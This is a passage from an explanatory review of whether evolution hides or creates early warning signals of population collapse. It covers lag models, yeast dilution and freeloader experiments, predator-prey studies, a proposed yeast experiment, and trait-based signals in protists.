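In the lag model, selection gets stronger the further the population falls behind, so there is no limit to how fast it can evolve. Osmond and Klausmeier (2017), in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment*, point out that all previous predictions of critical speeds effectively assumed that selection strengthens in this way. This is doubtful at large lags, because in water ten degrees too hot, a fish that can stand half a degree more than its neighbours dies along with them, so selection hardly favours it.

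Osmond and Klausmeier show that if selection weakens as a population falls further behind a changing environment, the population can evolve only up to a maximum speed. If it has to evolve faster than this, it falls further behind, which weakens selection more, so the lag keeps growing. The long-run growth rate jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero.

Suppose that births per animal are exp(−lag²/(2V)) per generation, a bell-shaped curve with its peak at no lag, and that deaths are always 0.3. V is still 10 and the optimum still moves at 0.05. Evolution is fastest at a lag of 3.16, where its speed is about 0.19 times G. With G = 0.5, the population keeps up easily and has a growth rate of 0.65 and an autocorrelation of 0.52. With G = 0.27, the growth rate is still 0.41 and the autocorrelation is 0.66. With G = 0.26, the population can no longer keep pace at any lag. Even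 at the exact threshold between these last two values, growth would be 0.31 and the autocorrelation no higher than 0.74, and many healthy populations have autocorrelation that high.

With G = 0.25, the population would then take about 400 generations to drift from a lag of 3.16 to 4.9, where its growth reaches zero. The recovery rate falls to zero during that drift, so the usual signals do appear, but only after the population can no longer keep up with the optimum. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for this situation, in which a population is still present but will die out unless conditions change. Undoing the last small change would not be enough to rescue the population. It could have followed an optimum moving at 0.048 if it had never fallen behind, but once its lag reaches 4.9, the optimum has to slow to less than 0.037 before the gap starts to close. Osmond and Klausmeier call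 this evolutionary hysteresis.

They also tested the generic warning signs on their model and found that the signs had little power to detect imminent extinction and required data that are hard to gather. This is the most direct evidence for masking among the published results here, but it is theoretical, and how often it matters depends on whether selection weakens at large lags in real species.

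Other models produce similar thresholds through different mechanisms. According to the University of Vienna's *Environmental change may lead to a sudden collapse of species ranges*, the biomathematician Jitka Polechová showed that adaptation can fail suddenly even when the environment changes gradually, and that a species' range may then shrink or break into separate populations. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, the thresholds depend on how predictable the environment is and how quickly it varies. Each combination favours one way of coping, such as plasticity or evolving to track the environment. Small changes that push a population into conditions favouring a different way of coping mostly lead to rapid collapse. So a population could be at risk because its environment has become more erratic, even if the average conditions that a monitoring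 programme would normally record have not changed.

### Evolution that looks like a warning

Evolution can also raise variance and autocorrelation in a population that is not approaching a collapse, most simply by producing a trend. In the removal model at h = 0.5, a population with no resistance is stable at 167 animals. If one animal acquires a resistance of 0.6, its descendants grow by 30% a day at that population level, which takes them from 5% to 95% of the population in about 20 days, and the total climbs towards 667. A 30-day window that includes the takeover has a standard deviation well over 100 animals, compared with about 23 normally if daily shocks have a standard deviation of 10. Neighbouring counts are also very similar during the climb, so both signals rise sharply while the population is being rescued. Removing the trend corrects this only if the smoother can follow a three-week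 rise.

Traits also recover more slowly than population size, which matters when the environment varies. In the lag model with G = 0.5, a gap in the trait closes by only 5% per generation, while a gap in population size closes at a rate of 0.45. If a single hot year permanently moves the optimum one unit ahead, the lag doubles to 2 and the population sinks towards 60% of what the habitat can support. After 14 generations, the extra lag has halved and the stable level is back to about 78%. An observer who timed this recovery would estimate λ at about 0.06, with an autocorrelation of 0.94, and conclude that the population was close to collapse, although it could keep up with an environment changing three times as fast. The observer would badly misjudge the distance to the threshold because the slow return reflects the speed of evolution rather than the rate at which population size recovers.

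Adaptation can keep a population from settling at one density. *Intra-specific diversity and adaptation modify regime shifts dynamics under environmental change* (Imbert, Poggiale and Gauduchon, 2024) simulates a prey species whose body size evolves. When prey are dense, they often meet competitors and predators, so selection favours large bodies, which win fights and resist attack but reproduce slowly. Eventually the prey reproduce too slowly to sustain the high density, and the population drops to a low one. Encounters are then rare, so selection favours smaller bodies and faster reproduction, and the population jumps back up. This cycle repeats indefinitely under constant predation. Someone who observed only the end of a high phase would see an abrupt collapse with no change in the environment to explain it. Records covering several cycles would show high variance and autocorrelation even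 though the population was not heading for extinction.

A population's genetic makeup can also pass through tipping points that have warning signals. Aguirre and Manrubia (2015), in *Tipping points and early warning signals in the genomic composition of populations*, modelled populations in which many combinations of genes do almost equally well. A slight environmental change can make the population switch from one dominant combination to another. As a switch approaches, the population takes much longer to reach its balance between mutation and selection, and small random changes in the environment make it flicker between the two combinations. These are the same symptoms as critical slowing down, but they concern which genes are common. The switch need not threaten the population's size, so slow recovery in gene frequencies does not by itself show that numbers are about to fall.

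### Models that moved the tipping point

In several published models, evolution changes the timing of a population's collapse. These models don't compute any warning signals, but they show what a researcher would have to detect from the population counts.

The simplest of the three models in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* describes a population with an Allee effect, in which each animal has the most offspring when its trait matches the environment. The population collapses at a stress level of 1.95 without heritable variation and at 2.2 with it. Between these levels, whether a population with heritable variation survives depends on how fast the stress rises. When stress rose to 2.0 at 0.02 a day, the population adapted in time, but when it rose to the same level at 0.04 a day, the population collapsed. High genetic variation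 prevented the collapse even under a fast rise.

The critical stress in this model depends on the population's average trait, so it keeps changing during the decline. A forecaster would have to know both the trait and the stress to say how close the population is to collapse. If the trait that protects against stress reduces survival only slightly, the model can also produce a temporary collapse. At stress between 1.95 and 2.46, the population then always persists in the long run, but a fast rise in stress still drives it to almost nothing before the trait adapts enough for numbers to recover. An observer could easily mistake this for a permanent collapse. The paper cautions that the mathematics lets a vanishingly small population keep evolving. A real population that has died out can return only if immigrants arrive, and at a stress of 2 they need a trait value above about 0.98 to establish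 themselves.

In Arnscheidt and Rothman's model, the speed of change alone can drive a population extinct. The population also has an Allee effect, so it dies out below a certain density, and its numbers respond about 500 times faster than its trait. If the optimum jumps by more than about 1.12 units at once, the population falls below that density and goes extinct. It can survive a much larger change if the change is slow enough. Evolution rescued the population when the optimum moved by 3 units over 1,200 time steps, but the population went extinct when the same change took 1,000 steps. The outcome depends on the total amount of change when the change is much faster than evolution, and on its speed when it is much slower. A second model, in which thousands of individual agents compete and mutate at random, gave nearly the same pattern in about 20,000 simulations, although the boundary between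 survival and extinction was blurred for slow changes.

Arnscheidt and Rothman stress that the healthy equilibrium never loses its stability, so the collapse is not a bifurcation. Their equations suggest that warning signals could still appear before it, unlike in the lake that floods too quickly for its fish. Population size responds so much faster than the trait that the lag acts on it like an ordinary slowly rising pressure. With no lag, population size recovers at a rate of about 5.9 per time unit. The rate falls to 2.0 at a lag of 1 and to 0.7 at a lag of 1.1, just before the fatal value. In the run that ended in extinction, the lag took more than a hundred time units to cover that last stretch, while the population responds within one or two. Frequent counts might therefore give a usable warning of this kind of extinction. Arnscheidt and Rothman did not simulate random shocks in the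 first model, so this is only a prediction from the equations.

Chaparro Pedraza and de Roos (2020) describe a case that is closer to masking. In their model, animals grow up in a nursery habitat and move to an adult habitat at a body size that can evolve. At time 100 the death rate in the adult habitat drops from 2 to 1.5, and population numbers begin to cycle. Selection then favours moving at a smaller size, the cycles shrink, and by about time 290 the numbers are close to where they were before the change. But the same selection carries the size at which they move past a tipping point, and the population abruptly shifts to a different state, with far fewer animals in the nursery and more in the adult habitat, where maximum body size falls by 32%. Before the shift, a manager would probably have concluded that the population had absorbed the disturbance.

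In this model, the same cause steadied the counts and raised the risk, so for 190 time units the falling variance would have wrongly suggested that the risk was falling. The trigger also lay far in the past, so a search for a recent environmental change would have found nothing. The comparison with extinction is limited because total biomass changed little and the fluctuations that shrank were regular cycles. Their disappearance does not show how the population would recover from random shocks as it approached the tipping point. The shift came later when there was less genetic variation, contrary to the usual advice that more variation makes a population safer.

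Imbert and colleagues found that evolution could either delay the prey's drop to low density or bring it forward, depending on how fast the prey evolved compared with the change in predation and on the state they started from. The prey evolved quickly at high density, where large numbers produce many mutations, and slowly at low density. When the team added a variable environment, rare body types died in larger proportions, so a diverse population suffered more deaths overall and dropped to low density at a lower level of predation than a uniform one. Diversity also delayed the return to high density when predation eased, although the average trait barely changed before that shift. In simulations with evolution switched off, prey numbers flickered between high and low density at constant predation, so that flickering came from chance alone.

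Adaptation also had a hidden drawback in the Monash microbe experiment. Monash Lens' *How do ecosystems collapse?* reports that species adapting to benign conditions became more sensitive to stress, which did no harm until the stress arrived.

### Models that computed the signals

Fewer models both let the population evolve and calculate the statistics that an observer would use. Osmond and Klausmeier's model does both, and its results were discouraging. Baruah, Ozgul and Clements (2022) got more encouraging results in *Community structure determines the predictability of population collapse*. They simulated communities of six species, which were either partners that benefit each other, as plants and pollinators do, or predators and prey. Each species had a trait that could evolve and that determined how strongly it interacted with the others. They then harvested one species at a time until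 it collapsed at a fold, with 100 runs per species and 600 per community type.

Signals from population counts were generally more reliable than signals from traits. The strength of a species' signals depended on its place in the community. Baruah and colleagues could use the width and depth of each species' "valley" to predict which species would give the strongest signals. The width is the range of population sizes from which a species returns to normal, and the depth is how strongly it returns. Signals computed for the whole community were also fairly reliable for predicting the loss of a single species.

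These results show that count-based signals can work in populations that evolve, but they are a mild test because of how the team modelled the harvest. The harvest removed animals regardless of their trait (s = 0 in the removal model), so no species could evolve resistance to it. Traits changed only in response to the other species. Evolution therefore had little opportunity to hide or stop the decline, and the counts may not perform as well for fish that evolve to avoid nets or bacteria that evolve to survive a drug.

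*Biodiversity loss through speciation collapse* (Zhang, Thibert-Plante and colleagues, 2019) simulates a collapse caused by evolution itself. In the model, a predator had split into two young species, each feeding in its own habitat and preferring mates like itself. The researchers then either made the water murky, so that animals found it harder to choose a mate or catch prey, or made the two habitats more alike. Under enough disturbance the two species merged, up to ten thousand times faster than they had formed. The researchers looked for warnings in population sizes, traits and 40 genetic markers that selection did not affect. All three could predict the merger, but changes in traits gave the most general and robust warning.

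That ranking is the opposite of the one in Baruah and colleagues' simulations, probably because the type of collapse differs. A harvested species loses animals, so the warning signal appears in its counts. Two species that merge may lose no animals, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the change happens in their traits. The best data to collect therefore depend on which type of collapse the observer fears.

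Models without evolution can also collapse without warning, so a weak or missing signal in an evolving population does not prove that evolution hid it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated a predator with its juvenile and adult prey. The predator's own counts gave no warning of its collapse, whichever groups the random shocks hit. When the shocks hit the adult prey, or all three groups together, every autocorrelation fell as the collapse approached. To show that adaptation hid a signal, a modeller has to run the same population without heritable variation and check that the signal returns.

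## Experiments on populations that evolved while being watched

No published experiment seems to have tracked warning signals both in living populations that could evolve and in matched populations that could not. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, nearly all on microbes. Some of the classic tests of the signals ran for many generations, but the researchers did not set out to track heritable change. Other teams followed evolution closely, but only one also computed warning signals.

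### How much the classic laboratory populations could have evolved

A yeast culture diluted 500-fold every day has to grow 500-fold to keep its density, which takes about nine doublings. In 2012 Dai and colleagues kept their cultures at fixed dilutions for nine days, or roughly 90 doublings. In 2015 Dai and colleagues raised the dilution by 10% a day, and the cultures went through about 150 doublings before they collapsed on day 16.

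A rough calculation gives the growth advantage a mutant would have needed to make up half of a culture in that time. Suppose each culture held 200 microlitres, the volume that the same laboratory used in later experiments, at about 60,000 cells per microlitre. At a dilution of 1,000, about 12,000 cells would start each new day. A mutant that begins as one of those cells needs about 13.5 more doublings than the others to make up half the culture. It would have to grow 9% faster than the others over 150 doublings, or 15% faster over 90 doublings. A mutant that grew 5% faster would make up less than 2% of the culture after 150 doublings. If better-growing variants already made up one cell in a thousand at the start, the required advantages drop to about 7% and 11%.

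Adaptation was possible in these experiments only if a large improvement was available. According to the growth model that the laboratory fitted to its yeast, cells that grew 5% faster at every density could survive a dilution of about 2,200 instead of 1,600, and under the 2015 schedule they would have collapsed three or four days later. The cultures actually collapsed close to the threshold that the team had mapped in short tests, which suggests that no such improvement had spread. A gain of 1% or 2% could have gone unnoticed, because the dilution rose in steps of 10%.

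This evidence is indirect, because the 2012 paper describes no sequencing and no test of whether the cells grew better at the end than at the beginning. The flat signals in the 2015 controls make it unlikely that adaptation to daily transfers produced the rise in the other cultures. But the controls never underwent high dilution, so they can't show whether the other cultures were adapting to it.

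Evolution could also have strengthened the signals, because the team computed them by comparing replicate cultures. Mutations arise by chance, so a useful one may spread in some cultures and not in others. If a tenth of the cultures settled at a density 30% above the rest, this difference alone would give a coefficient of variation of nearly 0.09. It would also raise the autocorrelation, as any permanent difference between cultures does. Nine days is probably too short for such differences to evolve, but they become a serious problem in longer experiments.

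Drake and Griffen's water fleas had only about eight generations between the first warning and the tipping point, so a new mutation could hardly have spread. Any adaptation would have had to come from differences among the founding animals.

Given more time, water fleas do evolve in ways that would change the signals. Biologists can hatch dormant eggs from dated layers of lake mud and compare the animals with their descendants. *Evolution of population dynamics following invasion by a non‐native predator* reports that water fleas from after the invasion had a higher uncrowded growth rate and carrying capacity than those from before it. In the removal model, when the population is close to its tipping point, at a daily removal of 0.5, raising the uncrowded growth rate by 10%, from 0.6 to 0.66, increases the recovery rate by 60%, from 0.10 to 0.16.

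### Yeast that share a culture with freeloaders

The same MIT laboratory also grew yeast populations whose genetic makeup changed from day to day. Yeast cells break down sucrose with an enzyme called invertase, and about 99% of the resulting sugar drifts away to feed other cells. A strain without the invertase gene can live on this sugar without using resources to make the enzyme. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed producers with non-producers, giving each strain a fluorescent protein of a different colour so that a machine could count both. Any change in the strains' proportions is evolution, although the researchers supplied the genetic variation themselves.

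Producers do better when cells are sparse, because the little sugar they keep for themselves is then most of what is available. Freeloaders do better when cells are dense and sugar is plentiful. In the laboratory's model, their growth rate is 6% higher than the producers' in rich conditions and 7.5% lower in poor ones. So freeloaders spread in a dense population, its sugar supply shrinks, its density falls, and producers gain again.

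In the mixed cultures, density and the share of producers each looked erratic on their own. When Sanchez and Gore plotted one against the other, the cultures followed regular spirals. Those that started with enough cells spiralled towards a stable mixture, and the rest went extinct even though their share of producers was rising.

At a daily dilution of 667, the stable mixture contained only about 9% producers, but cell counts would barely distinguish it from producers alone, since its density was 57,800 cells per microlitre compared with 59,600. To compare resilience, the team diluted cultures of both types 32,000-fold for one day. All six pure cultures recovered, while all six mixed ones died out. After repeating the test at ten strengths of shock, they concluded that the mixed populations were about five times less resilient.

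The mixed cultures, which contained freeloaders, were also more vulnerable to rapid change than the pure ones. When the dilution jumped from 667 to 1,739 in one step, all six pure cultures survived but only one of six mixed cultures did. All the mixed cultures survived when the team paused at 1,333 for ten days on the way, or raised the dilution gradually to the same level.

Sanchez and Gore did not compute warning signals, but their results show that a population can lose most of its resilience through evolution while its numbers and environment stay nearly the same. An observer who had used the density of a pure culture to estimate how large a loss it could survive would have been badly wrong once freeloaders spread.

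Rauch, Kondev and Sanchez (2017), in *Ecological resilience decreases and stability to freeloader invasion increases*, used the yeast data to calculate how a pure producer population changes as the dilution rises. It becomes less resilient but harder for freeloaders to invade. They found the same trade-off when they raised the death rate in a mathematical model of organisms that share a public good.

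This trade-off complicates monitoring. Warning signals are weakest under mild pressure, when a population of producers is far from its tipping point, which is also when freeloaders spread most easily. A weak signal may therefore reflect the population's current state accurately but be a poor guide to its state a month later. Near the tipping point, a population of producers is fragile even without freeloaders, and the signals are more likely to show it.

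Evolution can also reverse a collapse that freeloaders cause. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that share a compound protecting them from a lethal stress. The population crashed after freeloaders spread, but the crash could itself help producers recover.

### Warning signals in a mixed culture

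Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, computed warning signals in the same mixture of strains, but called the freeloaders parasites. In one experiment they grew about 20 replicates at each of six dilutions from 333 to 2,000 for nine days. In another they grew 30 replicates at each of eight dilutions from 50 to 1,600 for seven days, starting from different mixtures. The tipping point was at a dilution of about 2,000, and every culture died out at dilutions of 2,200 or more.

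As the dilution rose, the freeloaders declined so quickly that the producers faced less competition and became more numerous, reaching their highest density close to the tipping point. A monitor who counted only producers would have seen a growing population until shortly before it collapsed.

The coefficient of variation still gave a warning, rising sharply with dilution in both strains. A falling average contributed to the rise in the 2012 yeast, but the producers' average was increasing, so the spread between their cultures must have grown even faster than the coefficient did. The spread would have been larger still if the team had not removed cultures that were clearly dying.

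The other signals computed from a single strain did not work.

| Signal | Producers alone, 2012 | Producers with freeloaders |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Fell as dilution rose | Producers rose, freeloaders fell |
| Coefficient of variation | Rose more than fourfold | Rose sharply in both strains |
| Autocorrelation | Rose markedly at high dilution | No significant rise |
| Return time | Lengthened | No significant rise |

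The cycling between strains explains much of the failure. The team treated the two strains' densities as a pair and estimated what share of a gap from equilibrium remained after one day. At a dilution of 1,333, the share was 0.83, and the pair also circled its equilibrium at about 39 degrees a day, completing a circle in about nine days. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues showed mathematically that, near the tipping point, the autocorrelation of one strain approaches the remaining share multiplied by the cosine of this angle. Even at the tipping point, where the gap does not close at all, the autocorrelation would be only about 0.78 if the angle stayed at 39 degrees. An observer who assumed the population did not cycle would infer a recovery rate of 0.25 a day, with gaps that halve in less than three days, although the population was not recovering at all.

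The return time has a similar problem. Soon after a disturbance, one strain's density mostly reflects its position in the cycle. Slow recovery shows only in how the oscillations shrink over several nine-day cycles. Adding replicates does not help, because each culture has to run longer.

When the team used both strains together, they did find critical slowing down. The share of a gap from equilibrium that remained after a day rose with the dilution and approached one shortly before collapse. The last part of that rise is less certain, because the estimate at a dilution of 1,600 was 0.88 but fell to 0.80 when the team required their fitted model to oscillate, as the cultures did at lower dilutions. They considered 0.88 a better fit.

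This is the nearest thing to an observed case in which changes in genetic makeup hid a warning signal, but the comparison is weak. The mixed cultures had 20 to 30 replicates, while the pure cultures, taken from the 2012 study, had at least 46 per dilution. The team's simulations indicated that small samples make autocorrelation look lower than it is, so the missing rise could come from the cycles, the smaller sample or both. The yeast also did not evolve resistance to dilution, so the experiment does not test whether adaptation to a pressure hides its effects. The revised version, *Dynamics of a Producer-Freeloader Ecosystem on the Brink of Collapse* (2014), again recommends analysing interacting populations together.

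### Prey that evolve and keep their numbers steady

In the freeloader experiments, evolution made population counts harder to interpret, but it can also remove nearly all the variation from them. Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, grew algae together with rotifers that eat them, in vessels with a constant flow of fresh medium. When all the algae descended from one cell, both species went through short cycles, with rotifer numbers peaking a quarter of a cycle after the algae. When the algae were genetically varied, the cycles became longer and one species rose as the other fell.

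In some runs the algae stopped cycling. In one, the team added rotifers on day 12 and saw three ordinary cycles. Between days 45 and 55, although nobody had changed the conditions, the algae dropped to a low density and stayed there, while the rotifers continued to rise and fall about every 16 days. The team's explanation is that some algae can survive being swallowed but grow more slowly when nutrients are scarce. These defended algae replace the vulnerable ones when rotifers are common, and the vulnerable ones return when rotifers are rare. If the gains and losses match, the total algal density barely changes.

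The team did not measure the algae's genotypes in these runs, so this remains an inference for the rotifers. They got better evidence from the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. After about 75 hours, they added resistant bacteria with a genetic marker that let them count resistant and vulnerable bacteria separately. The total number of bacteria then steadied, while the number of viruses kept varying over five orders of magnitude in step with the share of vulnerable bacteria. In one run, the vulnerable bacteria became common enough for a direct check, and the resistant ones fell by almost exactly as much as the vulnerable ones rose. In two other runs, resistance arose by mutation during the experiment, and the total steadied in the same way.

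In mathematical models, this pattern appears when the predator and the vulnerable prey would cycle on their own, the defence works well, and it has only small drawbacks for the prey. Larger drawbacks produce visible cycles instead. The team found the same effect in a model of a sexual species with one gene for defence, but it depended on how well a single copy of the defended variant protected an animal.

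An analyst who computed variance from the total count of bacteria would see it fall sharply once resistance spread. This would correctly indicate that the population was safer, because most of the bacteria were no longer at risk from the virus, but it would not show that the virus had gone or had stopped mattering. Plotting bacterial numbers against virus numbers to extrapolate a tipping point would give a nearly flat line, like the one in the removal model when resistance keeps pace with removal. The steady total would also give no warning if the virus later overcame the resistance, which the virus strain in these experiments could not do but some others can.

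These experiments show that evolution can keep a pressure from showing up in population counts, but they did not test whether it can hide an approaching collapse, because nobody pushed the bacteria or algae towards a tipping point.

Yoshida and colleagues also simulated disturbing such a population, as an experimenter might do to measure its recovery rate directly. Even a small lasting change in the number of predators can let one type of prey replace the other, so the total number of prey shifts far more than it would in a uniform population. The size of the shift depends on whether predators were added or removed, and hardly at all on how many. A brief disturbance is safer if predator and prey have similar generation times. In that case, evolution changed the first response by no more than about a factor of two, though it could still alter the later return, for example by making it oscillate.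 If the predators live much longer than the prey, a brief change in their numbers lasts for many prey generations and has the same effect as a permanent one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The parts of a direct test already exist. Sanchez and Gore compared uniform and mixed populations under fast and slow change, and Yoshida and colleagues compared uniform and varied prey. Goitom, Kilsdonk and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid evolution leads to differential population dynamics and top‐down control*, compared water fleas from three periods in the history of one population that had adapted to changing numbers of fish. None of these experiments combined a rising pressure, a known tipping point and warning signals.

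Yeast in sucrose would be a good subject because researchers have already mapped its tipping points for dilution, sugar and salt. Salt may be the best choice because cells can evolve tolerance to it, but probably only up to a limit. The models suggest that adaptation is most likely to mask the warning signals when populations can no longer adapt further.

The hard part is stopping the control cultures from evolving. Starting them from a single cell removes the initial variation but does not prevent new mutations. A stricter method would be to measure each culture's density every day and restart it with the same number of cells from the ancestral strain. This would carry over the density, and therefore slow recovery, without carrying over mutations. The ancestral cells should first grow for a day in the same medium, because cells straight from a freezer would be slow to start growing. The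 evolving cultures would need the same counting and pipetting, so that handling errors affect both groups equally.

Both types of culture should face constant, slowly rising and rapidly rising pressure, which makes six groups. The slow rise has to leave enough time for evolution. If the pressure is dilution, raising the dilution factor by 3% a day would take it from 500 to 1,600 in about 39 days, or 380 doublings. That is enough for a mutant with a 5% advantage to grow from one cell in 12,000 to half the culture, which takes about 270 doublings. If the factor rose by 10% a day, the mutant would still be rare at the end.

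The number of replicates needed depends on how much evolution weakens the signal. If the autocorrelation reaches 0.87 in the restarted cultures but stays at 0.61 in the evolving ones, about 50 cultures per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The experiment would then need 300 cultures in total, which would fill five plates using only the 60 inner wells of each. If evolution lowers the autocorrelation only from 0.87 to 0.78, it would need about 200 cultures per group. Automated monitoring, which Cerini and colleagues used to follow a single-celled organism to collapse, would make the larger experiment more practical.

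The experimenter should also freeze a sample of every culture every few days. Sequencing these samples would show which mutations spread and whether the signals changed at the same time. More importantly, the experimenter could thaw the evolved cells and measure their tipping point again. Suppose the evolving cultures show weak signals at a dilution of 1,500. If their tipping point has moved to 2,200, the weak signals are correct, because collapse is still some way off. If it is still at 1,600, evolution has hidden the danger. Without the second measurement, the two cases look the same until the cultures die. Under constant pressure, a rise in the signals that appears only in the evolving cultures would be a false alarm caused by evolution.

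Masking is probably worst in slow-breeding species, so finding none in yeast would not rule it out in whales or forest birds. Finding masking in yeast would therefore be more informative than finding none.

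## Measuring traits as well as numbers

An experimenter can thaw old yeast cells and measure their tipping point again, but nobody can do that with whales or forest birds. Some ecologists propose a simpler check, which is to record individuals' traits as well as count them. A trait is a measurable feature, such as body length or swimming speed. Hunger and poison affect individuals before they affect numbers, since a starving animal usually loses weight before it dies or stops breeding. Traits may therefore give an earlier warning than counts, and they might also reveal that a population is adapting.

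### Adding body size to the counts

For *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul set up 60 tubes of *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, and gave each tube about 300 prey cells a day. They kept 15 tubes on this ration throughout. In the other 45, they cut the food steadily to zero from day 18, over 10, 15 or 20 days, with 15 tubes on each schedule. Every day they removed a tenth of the liquid from each tube, counted the predators in it by eye and measured their widths with an imaging machine.

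Body size can be a useful warning signal even if it doesn't show critical slowing down. Clements and Ozgul expected average size to fall as food ran out, and the spread of sizes perhaps to grow, because some individuals find more food than others. They combined these two measures with five count-based signals, three of which were versions of autocorrelation. For each day, they standardized each signal by subtracting its average so far and dividing by its standard deviation so far. They then reversed the sign of any signal that should fall before a collapse and added up the results. The total counted as a warning when it rose more than one or two standard deviations above its own running average. They tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven measures.

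They scored each combination by the share of collapses it detected minus the share of well-fed populations it wrongly flagged (informedness). The best scores were about 0.7 when food declined slowly and 0.6 when it declined fast. The most reliable combination overall was the coefficient of variation of the counts together with the average and standard deviation of body size. At the stricter threshold, the leading combinations detected up to 65% of collapses, flagged about 10% of the well-fed populations and gave up to 10 or 11 days' warning, or about 20 generations. The looser threshold gave up to 16 days' warning but flagged more than half of the well-fed populations.

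Clements and Ozgul also report that 85% of the most reliable combinations at the stricter threshold included body size, and about 60% at the looser one. But 96 of the 127 combinations include at least one measure of size, so 76% of a random selection would be expected to include it. Combinations with body size were under-represented among the best at the looser threshold. Better evidence for measuring size is that, at the stricter threshold, adding it raised the share of collapses detected and lowered the share of false alarms.

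The sample was also small. Only 37 of the 60 populations established themselves, and the analysis covers 16 starved populations and 10 well-fed controls. With so few controls, one extra false alarm lowers a score by 0.1. The best of 127 combinations will also look better on the data used to select it than on new data. The team calls the result preliminary.

Body size may have helped partly because the counts were poor, so traits may add less where observers can count accurately. Before regular sampling began, the tubes held about five predators per millilitre. A one-millilitre sample would therefore contain about five animals, and chance alone would give that count an error of around 45%. The average width of five animals is much more precise if they are all roughly the same size. All the starved populations died out, but the counts in ten of them were too noisy to show when growth fell below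 replacement, so the team left those ten out.

Another weakness of the alarm rule, which Clements and Ozgul acknowledge, is that a stable population will eventually cross any fixed threshold. If daily values were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations would have a 37% chance of giving at least one false alarm in 20 days and a 90% chance in 100 days. They suggest raising the threshold for longer records but did not test this.

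Clements, Baruah and Ozgul's *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation* reports a later experiment on another single-celled species, *Askenasia volvox*. They kept three populations with different traits in two qualities of habitat and warmed them quickly, slowly or not at all. Signals that used traits forecast collapse more reliably than signals from counts alone, whatever the habitat or the speed of warming.

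### When a trait shifts before numbers fall

Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, modelled a population whose best trait value moves when the environment changes, as in the lag model. The average trait follows that value through both evolution and plasticity. The trait started at 2, in the model's units, and its best value then fell by 1.5. They compared the proportional change in the trait with the proportional fall in population size over the next 20 generations.

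The two rules of the lag model explain why the speed of change matters. Each generation, the trait evolves by G × lag/V, while growth falls by lag²/(2V). Doubling the lag doubles the trait's response but quadruples the loss of growth. With G = 0.5, V = 10 and no plasticity, the first generation after a sudden jump looks like this:

| Jump in the best trait value | Change in the trait | Fall in numbers |
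|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 3.8% | 10.6% |

The trait changes more than population size after a jump smaller than about 2G divided by the starting trait value, and less after a larger one. Because G is the heritable variation, more of it lets the trait change more than population size under faster change.

In the team's simulations, the trait generally shifted before numbers fell when its best value took more than about 15 generations to move by 1.5 units. When the change was faster, numbers usually fell first. Strong plasticity let the trait shift first even under fast change, as long as individuals could perceive the change. Ground squirrels, for example, may use snow cover as a cue for when to leave hibernation, which works only while snow cover still matches the food supply. When the simulated cue carried no information, numbers could fall first even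 under slow change. A higher reproductive rate helped the trait shift first by keeping numbers up for longer, while declining heritable variation reduced its lead. At slow and medium speeds, the trait could also shift before the standard deviation and autocorrelation of the counts did, for both fold and transcritical bifurcations.

Whether the trait or population size appears to change first in this comparison depends on the scale used to measure the trait. If the trait had started at 20 instead of 2, the same absolute change would be a tenth as large proportionally, and population size would appear to change first far more often. Percentages make more sense for body size, which has a true zero, but they are still hard to compare with population declines because a population can shrink by 100% and an animal's length can't.

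Baruah and colleagues then applied the comparison to the *Didinium* data. When food declined fast, numbers fell before body size in seven of nine populations. At medium speed, body size shifted first in seven of nine. When food declined slowly, it shifted first in four of seven, little better than chance. They say the data support the model qualitatively, and the difference between the fast and medium treatments does fit it. The slow treatment fits less well, since it should have favoured the trait most. They attribute this to slow starvation changing body size too little to stand out against the fall in numbers.

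The experiment also cannot test the model's predictions about heritable variation, because the *Didinium* population was clonal and its changes in size were mostly plastic. The 15-generation limit does not carry over directly either. At two generations a day, even the fast treatment took about 20 generations to remove the food, and nobody knows how far that moved the best body size in the model's units.

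Heritable variation, plasticity and fast reproduction help a population survive and also help its traits shift early. Trait-based warnings should therefore work best in the populations most able to cope, and worst in slow-breeding species with little variation left. Adaptation is also most likely to mask count-based signals in those species.

### The sequence in polluted *Paramecium*

Cerini, Childs and Clements (2024) argue in *Timeline to collapse* that several traits should change in a predictable order. Behaviour should change first because it can change within hours or days. Body size and other physical features take longer, up to about a generation. Birth and death rates change next, which makes the counts less stable, and finally numbers fall. For example, a seabird that runs short of food may first fly further to find it. If the extra food does not replace the energy used on the longer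 flights, the bird loses weight or feeds its chicks less, and in time the colony shrinks.

In 2025 Cerini and colleagues tested this order on *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, in 30 small dishes. After two weeks of growth, they gave ten dishes daily doses of copper sulphate that increased over ten days, put five predatory flatworms into each of another ten, and left the other ten alone. A camera on a robotic arm filmed every dish for 12 seconds every three hours, about eight times per generation. Software counted the cells and measured their speed and length. The team defined collapse as a fall below 10% of the population's earlier level.

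The copper-treated populations changed in the expected order. The table gives the time at which their average trend separated from that of the controls.

| Change in the copper-treated populations | Generations after the first dose | Generations before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming slowed | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Body length fell | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Coefficient of variation of the counts rose | 4.2 | 1.1 |
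| Numbers fell | 4.8 | 0.5 |

Warning signs in behaviour therefore appeared about twice as long before the collapse as those in the counts. Assuming no copper was lost, the cells slowed when the dish held about half the dose that kills a dense population, and the populations collapsed on about the day the dish reached the full dose.

A second analysis, which looked for a bend in each population's own trend, found the same order but put the changes in speed and length only a third of a generation apart, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. It dated the fall in numbers to 6.0 generations after the first dose, later than the first analysis dated the collapse itself. The order in which behaviour, body and numbers changed is therefore better supported than any particular interval between the changes.

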